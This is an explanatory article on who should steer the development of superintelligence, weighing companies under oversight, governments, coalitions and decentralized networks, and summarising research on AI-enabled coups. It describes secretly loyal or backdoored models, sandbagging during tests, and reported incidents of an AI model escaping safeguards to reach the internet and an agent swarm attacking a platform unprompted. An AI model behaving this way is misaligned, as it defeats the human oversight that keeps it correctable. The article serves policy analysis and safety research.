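# Who should steer the arrival of superintelligence: companies, governments or a decentralized network

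## What is being decided, and who decides it now

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. If one of them succeeds, people will have to decide when to train such systems, whose orders the systems obey, who may use them and who can switch them off. Whoever makes those decisions could gain great power over everyone else. The debate is about whether companies, one government, several governments or a decentralized network should make them.

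People disagree about how near superintelligence is. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. The same outlet quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of that. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software, so who they are matters a good deal on her view too.

### The basic terms

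Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an earlier milestone, AI that can do about every mental task a skilled human can. Definitions differ in the details. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties AGI in its Charter to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Ben Goertzel, a researcher who heads the decentralized-AI venture SingularityNET, offers a different test, quoted in Koetsier's *AGI*. He says an AGI copes with situations far from its training at least as well as people do, and a superintelligence does so "way, way better than people".

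Under Executive Order 14434, the US executive branch now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so a US office with "Super Intelligence" in its name may be working on ordinary software.

The idea that superintelligence might follow quickly once machines match humans goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any human at every such task would design better machines than humans can. Its successors would design better ones still, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement. Good's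 argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast, since each round of improvement could get harder or have to wait for chips and experiments.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the remaining vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom considered takeoffs ranging from days to decades. A six-month lead would matter little in a thirty-year takeoff but might be decisive in a six-week one. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A holder who used it fully could create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top that no rival can challenge. Bostrom meant the word neutrally, so it covers both a democratic world government and a global dictatorship.

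Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Even a perfectly aligned system would serve somebody's aims, so alignment doesn't settle who should steer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, doubt that it would even keep humans in charge. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is.

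A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

### Four decisions and who makes them

Steering the transition involves at least four decisions: when to train a new model and when to hold off, what rules and whose orders the model follows, who gets access, and who can stop it. Different people could make each decision, but at the end of 2026 companies make most of them.

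Timing is the clearest example of a decision that companies now make. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and denied that any security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In each case the company weighed the risks itself and could have decided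 otherwise.

Amodei wants Congress to take over part of this by requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days and, as The Business Times reports, by giving the US government authority to halt development temporarily. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants required by law. Competition probably explains the gap, since he calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

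The rules a model follows attract less attention, though they may matter more. A model takes instructions from the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it, and the person typing. During training, developers decide which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI publishes its ranking in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in what it calls a constitution. Both broadly put the company's own rules first, then the business customer's instructions, then the user's. American lawmakers have largely left that ranking to the companies, while the Chinese government's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

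Developers choose whether to release a model, to whom and on what terms. Governments mostly regulate the inputs. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Amodei has backed three bills that would tighten those restrictions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes that government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The European Commission already has a similar power. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That power applies to sales in Europe, so it does not cover a training run in Texas.

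The remaining question is who can stop a system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down if it notices the trouble and the model is still where the company put it. OpenAI's September incident gives reason to doubt that those conditions will always hold. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Amodei's request for a government power to halt development suggests that American officials can do little today.

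Washington's measures so far include an incident hotline with China, which Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) describes two others: a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal policy, and an accord under which companies promise internal controls and outside auditors. US states have led on binding regulation. All of this could change soon, because the Democrats won the November midterm elections and many of them want stricter rules.

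"The company" also includes several people and interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and in November 2026 it also became a listed company with outside shareholders. In an opinion piece for the *Indian Express*, Sharma and Monalisa argue that voters can remove a government and litigants can challenge a law, but AI companies make many of their most important decisions where the public can neither see nor influence them.

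### Three things "decentralized" can mean

Nearly everyone in this debate claims to oppose concentrated power, and many of them propose decentralization as the solution. The word covers three arrangements, any of which can exist without the other two. The first is having many developers, so that no single one sets the pace. The second is wide access, so that many people can use powerful AI. The third is shared governance, in which many parties have a vote on how developers build and use it.

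The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. This made access about as wide as possible, because anyone could download, run and modify the model. But one company had trained it, and users had no vote on the training data, the timing or the decision to publish.

Several competing American AI developers are within months of one another at the frontier, but the leading ones keep their best model weights private and make their own decisions. A customer turned away by one company can try another, but having several developers doesn't help if they all refuse.

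CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is the best example of shared governance with neither rivalry nor open access. It runs one accelerator complex, and more than twenty member states govern the laboratory through a council in which each has one vote. An AI project modeled on CERN would have a single developer and many governing states, and it might give the public no access.

OpenAI's own writing shows how easily different meanings of "decentralized" are confused. Its *Our principles*, published in 2026, contrasts a future in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman's alternative is access for end users and doesn't include a varied field of competing providers. In OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of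 the future*, Altman and Brockman do write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Neither access nor competition gives a ChatGPT user any say over when OpenAI trains its next model.

### An old worry

People feared concentrated control of AI before the products existed. When OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company in December 2015, its founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to spread broadly and evenly (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI's page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day as the announcement, and the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have "as is possible safely". By including "safely", the founders allowed that safety might limit how far to spread the technology.

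OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI meant this promise to prevent a careless race by reducing the number of competitors. The Charter already contains much of the present disagreement, because steps that make a race safer can also leave one project with all the power.

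By 2026 people inside the companies were naming their own employers as part of the problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who found it "somewhat awkward" to list AI companies as a tier of risk just after authoritarian governments. He pointed to their data centers, expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026), who is at OpenAI, gave his personal view that concentration of power is the largest risk in the long run. He wants a balance in which no actor can dominate the rest and no malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, rather than power spread as widely as possible.

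### Five answers

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development in the meantime and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Such a ban would still leave open the question of control, because someone would have to enforce it at home and abroad.

Among people who expect superintelligence to arrive, Goertzel counts four contenders to build AGI first: China's state and companies together, the US government, the American technology giants, and an open, decentralized challenger. His list concerns who might win. Proposals about who *should* steer fall into five groups:

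- Companies under public oversight: private developers go on building the systems, while public authorities set binding rules, inspect the work and can halt it.
- One national government: a single state brings the most advanced development into one project under its own command.
- A coalition of states: several countries, in most versions democracies, build or control the most advanced AI together and share the votes.
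- Many competing developers: rivalry among companies, together with wide access to their models, keeps any one of them from dominating.
- A decentralized network: AI runs on many independently owned machines, and no single owner can direct or stop it.

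## How a small group could use advanced AI to take power

The five answers differ on whom to trust, but they all respond to the danger that someone in control of very capable AI could use it to take over a country, and might then be very hard to remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes in detail how that could happen.

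An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, though they make no claim about how many of these people would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone first seeks a moderate amount of power, perhaps without a coup in mind. The motive may be ambition or a belief that a rival would do something terrible with that power.

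The AI systems in this scenario outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can run robots that replace soldiers. They are far more capable than the systems that existed when the scenario was written.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to produce something to tax. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball traces political power to this dependence. He writes that a state's monopoly on force has always consisted of human beings, and that taxes on other human beings have paid for it. He cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that political leaders have "nothing to support them" except opinion.

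This gives ordinary people a veto, though an unreliable one. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations showed the country that something was badly wrong, and Nixon was out of office within a year. Davidson and colleagues mention the episode alongside corporate whistleblowers and soldiers who refuse to join coups.

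Capable enough AI could take away people's power to block a government by refusing to cooperate. Ball describes a state that can use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police, gets its revenue from data centers rather than wages, and automates much of its bureaucracy. If citizens of such a state went on strike or refused to pay taxes, the government would lose little. He adds that people could lose their influence this way while still voting in regular elections.

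A small group might be able to use AI to seize power while most soldiers and nearly all civil servants are still human. Coup plotters have historically succeeded with a few battalions, as long as they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A country could therefore be at risk once anyone controls enough obedient machines to do the same.

The aftermath could also differ from that of an ordinary coup. A junta has to keep its backers content because they can turn on it. A ruler with AI workers could replace even the allies who helped with the takeover, and could leave behind AI systems that keep pursuing the same goals indefinitely. However, Davidson and colleagues note that someone who controls only one state still faces other states, which could prevent such permanent rule. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, they think its leaders might eventually gain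 control of the others.

### How many AI workers one company could run

Part of the argument rests on the sheer amount of labor that AI could put in a few hands. Davidson and colleagues start from a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. It gives the largest AI company in 2030 the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centers. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume that the company gets 40% of that in practice:

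10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second.

Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI system gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company can run somewhere between these two numbers of copies:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or one million

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion

The copies could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker puts in about 1,800, so the copies would match roughly 5 million to 50 billion human workers. They could also think faster than people. A copy running around the clock at ten times human speed would do a month's thinking in a day, although a fixed number of chips could run fewer copies at that speed.

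The range, from five million workers to fifty billion, spans a factor of ten thousand. About 20 million people (counted as full-time workers) do research and development worldwide, so the low end is a quarter of that workforce and the high end is 2,500 times its size. Davidson and colleagues say that AI could direct orders of magnitude more labor at military research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does today. This is true at the high end, but at the low end it holds only for fields that now employ some tens of thousands of people or fewer. Davidson and colleagues favor the high end, or even higher, because recent AI progress suggests to them that matching a brain takes relatively little computation, and because they expect AI researchers to quickly find ways to use even less.

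Whatever the number, the calculation assumes the company devotes all its chips to these workers, leaving none for customers or for training the next model. It also counts only mental work, and a million AI weapons designers would still need factories, materials and somewhere to test their designs. Robots might eventually do the physical work cheaply. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to under $1, but only after manufacturers had scaled up production and greatly improved the robots.

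### Singular loyalty

Whether a large AI workforce gives someone power over a country depends partly on whom the AI workers obey. An AI system has a singular loyalty if its developers openly build it to obey one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers, engineers and the press would push for military and government systems that follow the law. But they worry that this pressure won't be enough, and they give three hypothetical cases.

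At an AI company, managers want a system to replace senior engineers. Some staff ask for ethical limits on what it will do, but the managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The finished system follows any legal instruction, including some that could later help with a coup.

In the military case, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to deploy robot soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which to follow when the two conflict, so some of the robots would carry out an illegal order.

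The third case involves more open ambition. A popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

Nobody has to be planning a coup in the first two cases, where the company wants productive engineers and the army wants its robots quickly. Singular loyalty is therefore harder to guard against than a plot, because a leader can ask for obedient systems for ordinary reasons and only later realize that they make a coup possible.

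Telling AI systems to obey the law could help prevent coups, but that instruction is hard to make precise. Institutional leaders have legitimate authority, and an army that questioned every order would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law is. An AI system may also know less about current events than a human officer, and a plotter could feed it false information. Davidson and colleagues doubt that it's easy to specify behavior that reliably blocks coups without making the systems much less helpful at legitimate work.

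Leaders have a selfish reason for restraint, because their successors would inherit whatever they built. A president who creates an obedient robot army may leave it to a successor from the opposing party. US senators have kept the filibuster for similar reasons, although a simple majority could abolish it.

Companies can refuse as well. Gautam Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, that Anthropic and the US Department of Defense have been in conflict over Anthropic's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal might help prevent singular loyalty in an army, but a government that wants such weapons can try another supplier.

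### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or body it's supposed to work for. People usually compare such a system to a spy, since it would do its job well and pass its tests, but work for its hidden master when it mattered.

Foreign agents, officials or senior employees might try to create a secretly loyal AI system, but Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely source. Today an executive would need help from many skilled engineers, any of whom could reveal the plan. That changes once AI systems do most AI development. An executive whose AI engineers are openly obedient could have them make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could then pass that loyalty on to the next. Eventually an army might buy a system that had inherited it. The first step is the hardest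 because other AI models might detect and oppose the attempt. After that, the systems developing AI would be part of the scheme, and only human overseers could catch them.

Researchers have tested parts of this. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a language model could behave normally until it was given a particular cue and then write insecure code. The safety training they tried afterward failed to remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models.

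In a later experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams identified the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data.

Neither experiment produced a loyalty to anyone. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty, in which a system works flexibly and reliably for its hidden master, from a backdoor, which triggers a few preset behaviors on rare inputs. The 2024 models had backdoors. The model in the auditing experiment had a broader concealed aim, but that aim was to get high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, not to serve a person. In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues considered the deception that researchers could train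 into models basic and easy to discover, and they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

The auditing result suggests that outsiders can find a model's hidden aim if the developer gives them enough access. But a developer with something to hide could refuse to share the training data, citing national security or trade secrets. The auditors would also have to rely on weaker AI than the developer's, and a model built by superhuman engineers might conceal its aims far better than the one those four teams examined. However, detection tools will improve too, and giving a model a sophisticated loyalty might require unusual training that leaves obvious traces in the data. Nobody has yet tested whether well-equipped auditors can detect a sophisticated hidden loyalty.

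### Exclusive access

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous when governments and armies use AI widely. A small group could also gain a great deal of power just by having much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had equally good AI, it would still be hard for a few people to take over a country, because others could use their own AI to resist.

They expect access to narrow in two ways. One is a fall in the number of leading developers. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. Rising costs could force some developers out, a government could merge several of them, and the first to automate AI research could pull away from the rest. There is also evidence against this. More than twenty groups have trained models in the most expensive class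 since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. So far, the leading American companies remain within months of one another.

Access could also narrow inside a company, whether or not it has close rivals. Employees now use powerful models months before the public does, sometimes in versions with few safety restrictions. As models become better at hacking or weapons design, a company has good reason to let fewer of its staff use them. But a chief executive could claim an exemption and have the usage logs switched off, citing productivity or legal liability. If AI systems then replace the researchers, hardly anyone below the top may still have access. Outsiders might not realize how capable the internal models had become. When Davidson and his colleagues wrote, no rule required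 companies to tell the public what such models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when tested.

Sam Altman reportedly described three possible endgames for AI to OpenAI's staff. In one, a single developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. Altman called this outcome terrible, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to competitors.

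### The routes to power

The three risk factors reinforce one another, and Davidson and colleagues show how with a fictional example. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project led by Dr. Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Nobody outside the project has AI capable enough to detect it. The army deploys drones and tanks that run on these later systems, and when the president moves toward war, Reeves has robots surround the White House. At least at first, Reeves believes he is preventing a catastrophe.

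A small group could use military AI to stage a coup in several ways. A head of state could give the order to robots that obey the commander-in-chief even when his orders are illegal. Someone outside the chain of command could use superhuman hacking to take over machines the army already has. Preventing both kinds of coup would require clear rules about whose orders count, to stop the head of state, and good computer security, to stop the hacker.

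A company could also build its own armed force. AI systems would design autonomous weapons and robots would make them, so there would be few human workers to alert the authorities. As a precedent for a large private army, Mukunda points to the British East India Company, which collected taxes, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. These soldiers swore their oath to the company rather than the Crown. The company ruled much of India for over a century, until the British state took over its territory and troops after the uprising of 1857. That uprising began as a mutiny by the company's own Indian soldiers. A company with an army of machines might not depend on human obedience in this way.

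A plotter without military AI could still attempt a conventional coup with human soldiers. Much of the difficulty is working out who would join and who would inform the authorities. Someone with exclusive access to an AI that excels at strategy could plan better than the people trying to stop them and produce more persuasive propaganda. This route differs least from past coups, and soldiers could still stop it by refusing to take part.

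An elected leader might not need a coup, or might need one only at the end. Political scientists call the gradual dismantling of a democracy by its own leaders "backsliding". AI could find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, monitor opponents at low cost and do the jobs of officials who object. Courts or voters might approve many of the individual steps, which makes it harder to say when resistance is justified than it would be in a military coup.

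A small group could also take power without anyone breaking the law. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes such a future America in the introduction to an interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. People accept this because they're getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what information people see.

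Davidson and colleagues mention a related possibility that they leave out of their main analysis: a company with an AI monopoly could outgrow the state. It would expand faster than the rest of the economy until it owned nearly everything. Companies today are very far from this size. None earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

### How likely it is

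In an essay for Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, the LessWrong user "nonplus" tried to estimate how likely these routes are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives an overall chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen would get a contribution of about 12% from this source, and would still have to consider what happens if one of them doesn't. The outcome is also more extreme than a coup, so a general who used AI to seize a mid-sized country and got no further wouldn't count.

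Routes involving presidents, prime ministers or dictators account for more than half of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

nonplus describes these figures as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, with wide ranges. There is no track record of AI-enabled coups to check them against, and another careful author could arrive at 5% or 50%. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. If the ranking is even roughly right, moving AI from companies to a government wouldn't remove the danger and could make it worse.

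Amodei made a similar point in a September 2026 CBS interview, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, saying that a single government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". He wanted some kind of joint governance by several elected governments. The interviewer had just asked whether he would give up his technology to the government, so this was a convenient view for him to hold, but it also fits the estimates above.

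### Would the AI keep the power for itself?

Many people who study AI risk think the main danger comes from the AI itself. They argue that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a general who used one to stage a coup would lose power to it. They therefore see human tyranny as a distraction from the larger problem of alignment.

Davidson and colleagues reply that coups are a risk whether or not alignment works. If it works, a developer can align AI to a few people as readily as to society at large. If it fails and nobody notices, a plotter may use a system that only appears loyal, and the coup could succeed until the system takes over. The risk of a human coup falls only when the AI is obviously misaligned, since few plotters would trust it. Progress on alignment therefore makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator, because the AI is more likely to obey.

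Others question whether the distinction between human and AI takeovers matters. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post on extreme power concentration, reports two objections to it. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers at the time might not be able to tell which kind they were seeing. The second is that most of the value of the future would be lost in either case.

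The distinction matters for deciding what to do now. Someone worried mainly about rogue AI may want a few trusted people to keep the most powerful systems in a closely guarded facility, but anyone worried mainly about coups will see those people as the threat. Some measures help with both risks, particularly searching models for hidden aims, because a secret loyalty would look much the same to an auditor as a hidden goal that arose by accident. But a person who is nearly certain that alignment will fail has good reason to give coups less weight than this debate usually does. The 23% estimate assumes that alignment succeeds, so it gives that person no reason to reconsider.

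### Could a government stop a company?

A company may not be able to seize a country that has an army, a police force and tax inspectors. Its data centers stand on some government's territory and need enormous amounts of electricity, so officials could cut the power or arrest the executives. A government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it, which is the main reason nonplus gives company-led routes only about 8%.

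The argument is strong, but it assumes that the government knows what is happening and that its own systems work. A company might keep its best models internal and hide what they can do. If the army has bought secretly loyal systems from the company, ordering the army in won't help. Davidson and colleagues think both problems are worse when one developer is far ahead of the rest. Nobody outside that developer would have the expertise to inspect its models, and the government would depend on it as the only supplier. They think safeguards such as outside audits and access for several independent bodies could make the risk of coups very low if work on them starts early.

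A government may also be able to stop a company but choose not to. Mukunda notes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of Britain's House of Commons owned East India Company stock or received payments from the company. The state took away the company's army about eighty years later. He sees the beginnings of something similar in a Democratic primary for one New York congressional seat, on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million, though they backed different candidates and so were partly spending against one another.

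The most worrying case is one in which the government doesn't want to stop the company because the head of government is the company's partner. A president who wants to stay in power lacks the AI, and the company lacks legal authority and protection from the police, so each can supply what the other needs. The usual reassurance that the state will restrain companies doesn't hold here, and nonplus ranks this route as one of the two most likely.

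## The case for leaving it to companies under public oversight

Perhaps the best argument for letting private developers build superintelligence while a government sets and enforces the rules is that it keeps the two apart. This is safer if a president and an AI company can each supply what the other lacks. Each can obstruct the other, so a would-be ruler has to win over both. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calls this "a kind of dual veto". Nationalizing the industry would remove one of the two vetoes.

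The other arguments are more practical. Companies already employ the people who know how to train and test these systems. When Bostrom wrote his paper in mid-2025, he knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international body. A state that took over would have to raise enormous sums of money and persuade the researchers to stay, possibly during the most dangerous months of the transition.

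Companies can also change course faster than a legislature can force them to. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Bostrom compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, which depends on field commanders' judgment because it can't be run by regulation.

Anthropic's recent behavior gives this some support. The company postponed training its next model, delayed the internal use of another, and moved staff from development to safety and security work. It plans to move 100 more, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. But Bostrom's comparison also implies, as he accepts, that the faster things move, the more depends on the values and competence of whoever happens to hold the key posts.

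Competition might improve the companies' decisions. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice made the difference. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because rivals follow Anthropic toward superintelligence as well as toward a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate.

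### What the companies propose

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on how far AI has come in developing its own successors. It reports that AI systems are doing a growing share of the company's development work. The paper says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready. It argues that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

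Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the conditions attached to that option. Developers would need a way to verify that others around the world had slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if such a system existed and other developers near the frontier did the same. The statement therefore committed the company to very little in June.

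Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who told Anthropic that it wanted "the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic was advertising an option it had no plan to use, with its coming stock-market listing in mind. Marcus was at least partly wrong, because Anthropic has since delayed training without waiting for global verification, and it announced the delay after the listing. But a delay of about six weeks is much less than a pause, and Anthropic released two new frontier models the same month.

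By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

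He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, since rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law.
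- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the same article, Amodei says companies should set standards among themselves while laws are pending, with evaluators making it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises.

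Much therefore depends on the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some outside evaluators access, but thezvi reports that neither shows them everything an employee would see, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In the role Amodei describes, evaluators also only check and report, so one who finds something alarming can tell people about it but can't stop the training run.

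In November Amodei asked for legislation to fill that gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that a developer must meet before going further. These would be in addition to the waiting period and the government power to block a model. Common Dreams describes his plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, with more explicit limits.

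Amodei, the leading advocate of company leadership, wants stronger oversight than he is under now. He wants the federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from liability for harm because they complied with it. He also says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

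Oversight leaves open who owns the companies and who shares in the proceeds. Bostrom proposes open global investment. Under this model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them, and a host government regulates the work while promising not to seize the companies. He thinks the model roughly resembles the present situation, which is part of its appeal.

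His most detailed example is a single American company that he calls AGI Corp. Its shares trade publicly, and foreign governments, including America's rivals, may buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities and other organizations meant to benefit humanity hold a significant portion. The US government can forbid unsafe products and even halt work on more advanced models until the company meets its standards. In return, it pledges not to nationalize the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

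Bostrom doesn't expect investors to rely on pledges alone. AGI Corp could keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad, where the US government couldn't easily confiscate them. He also suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each, and having the American data centers run only while enough of those countries send regular signed messages. No single country could stop the project, but two-thirds of them together might. It's hard to imagine an American president accepting this for machines that the army depends on.

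The company could separate profits from control by issuing three classes of shares. All three pay the same profits, but in Bostrom's illustration a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone might buy Class A, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or C. Founders could receive Class C.

Suppose founders hold 1% of the shares, all Class C, and everyone else holds Class A. For every 100 shares, the founders have 1,000 votes and everyone else has 99, so the founders control about 91% of the vote. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but nothing in the model guarantees it, so a company could be open to investors everywhere and still be controlled by a few people.

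#### One company or several

The government might help a single company stay ahead by restricting rivals' access to advanced chips, waiving antitrust rules so that the company can buy its rivals, or refusing to license anyone else. A developer with a large lead has time to stop and test its safeguards. If several companies are competing, one that stops may lose to a less scrupulous rival. But customers get lower prices, and no single company has as much influence.

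Bostrom doesn't choose between the two. He thinks the answer depends on whether AGI is another general-purpose technology, for which competition usually works well, or is so dangerous that its development needs close coordination.

#### Why he prefers it to a government project

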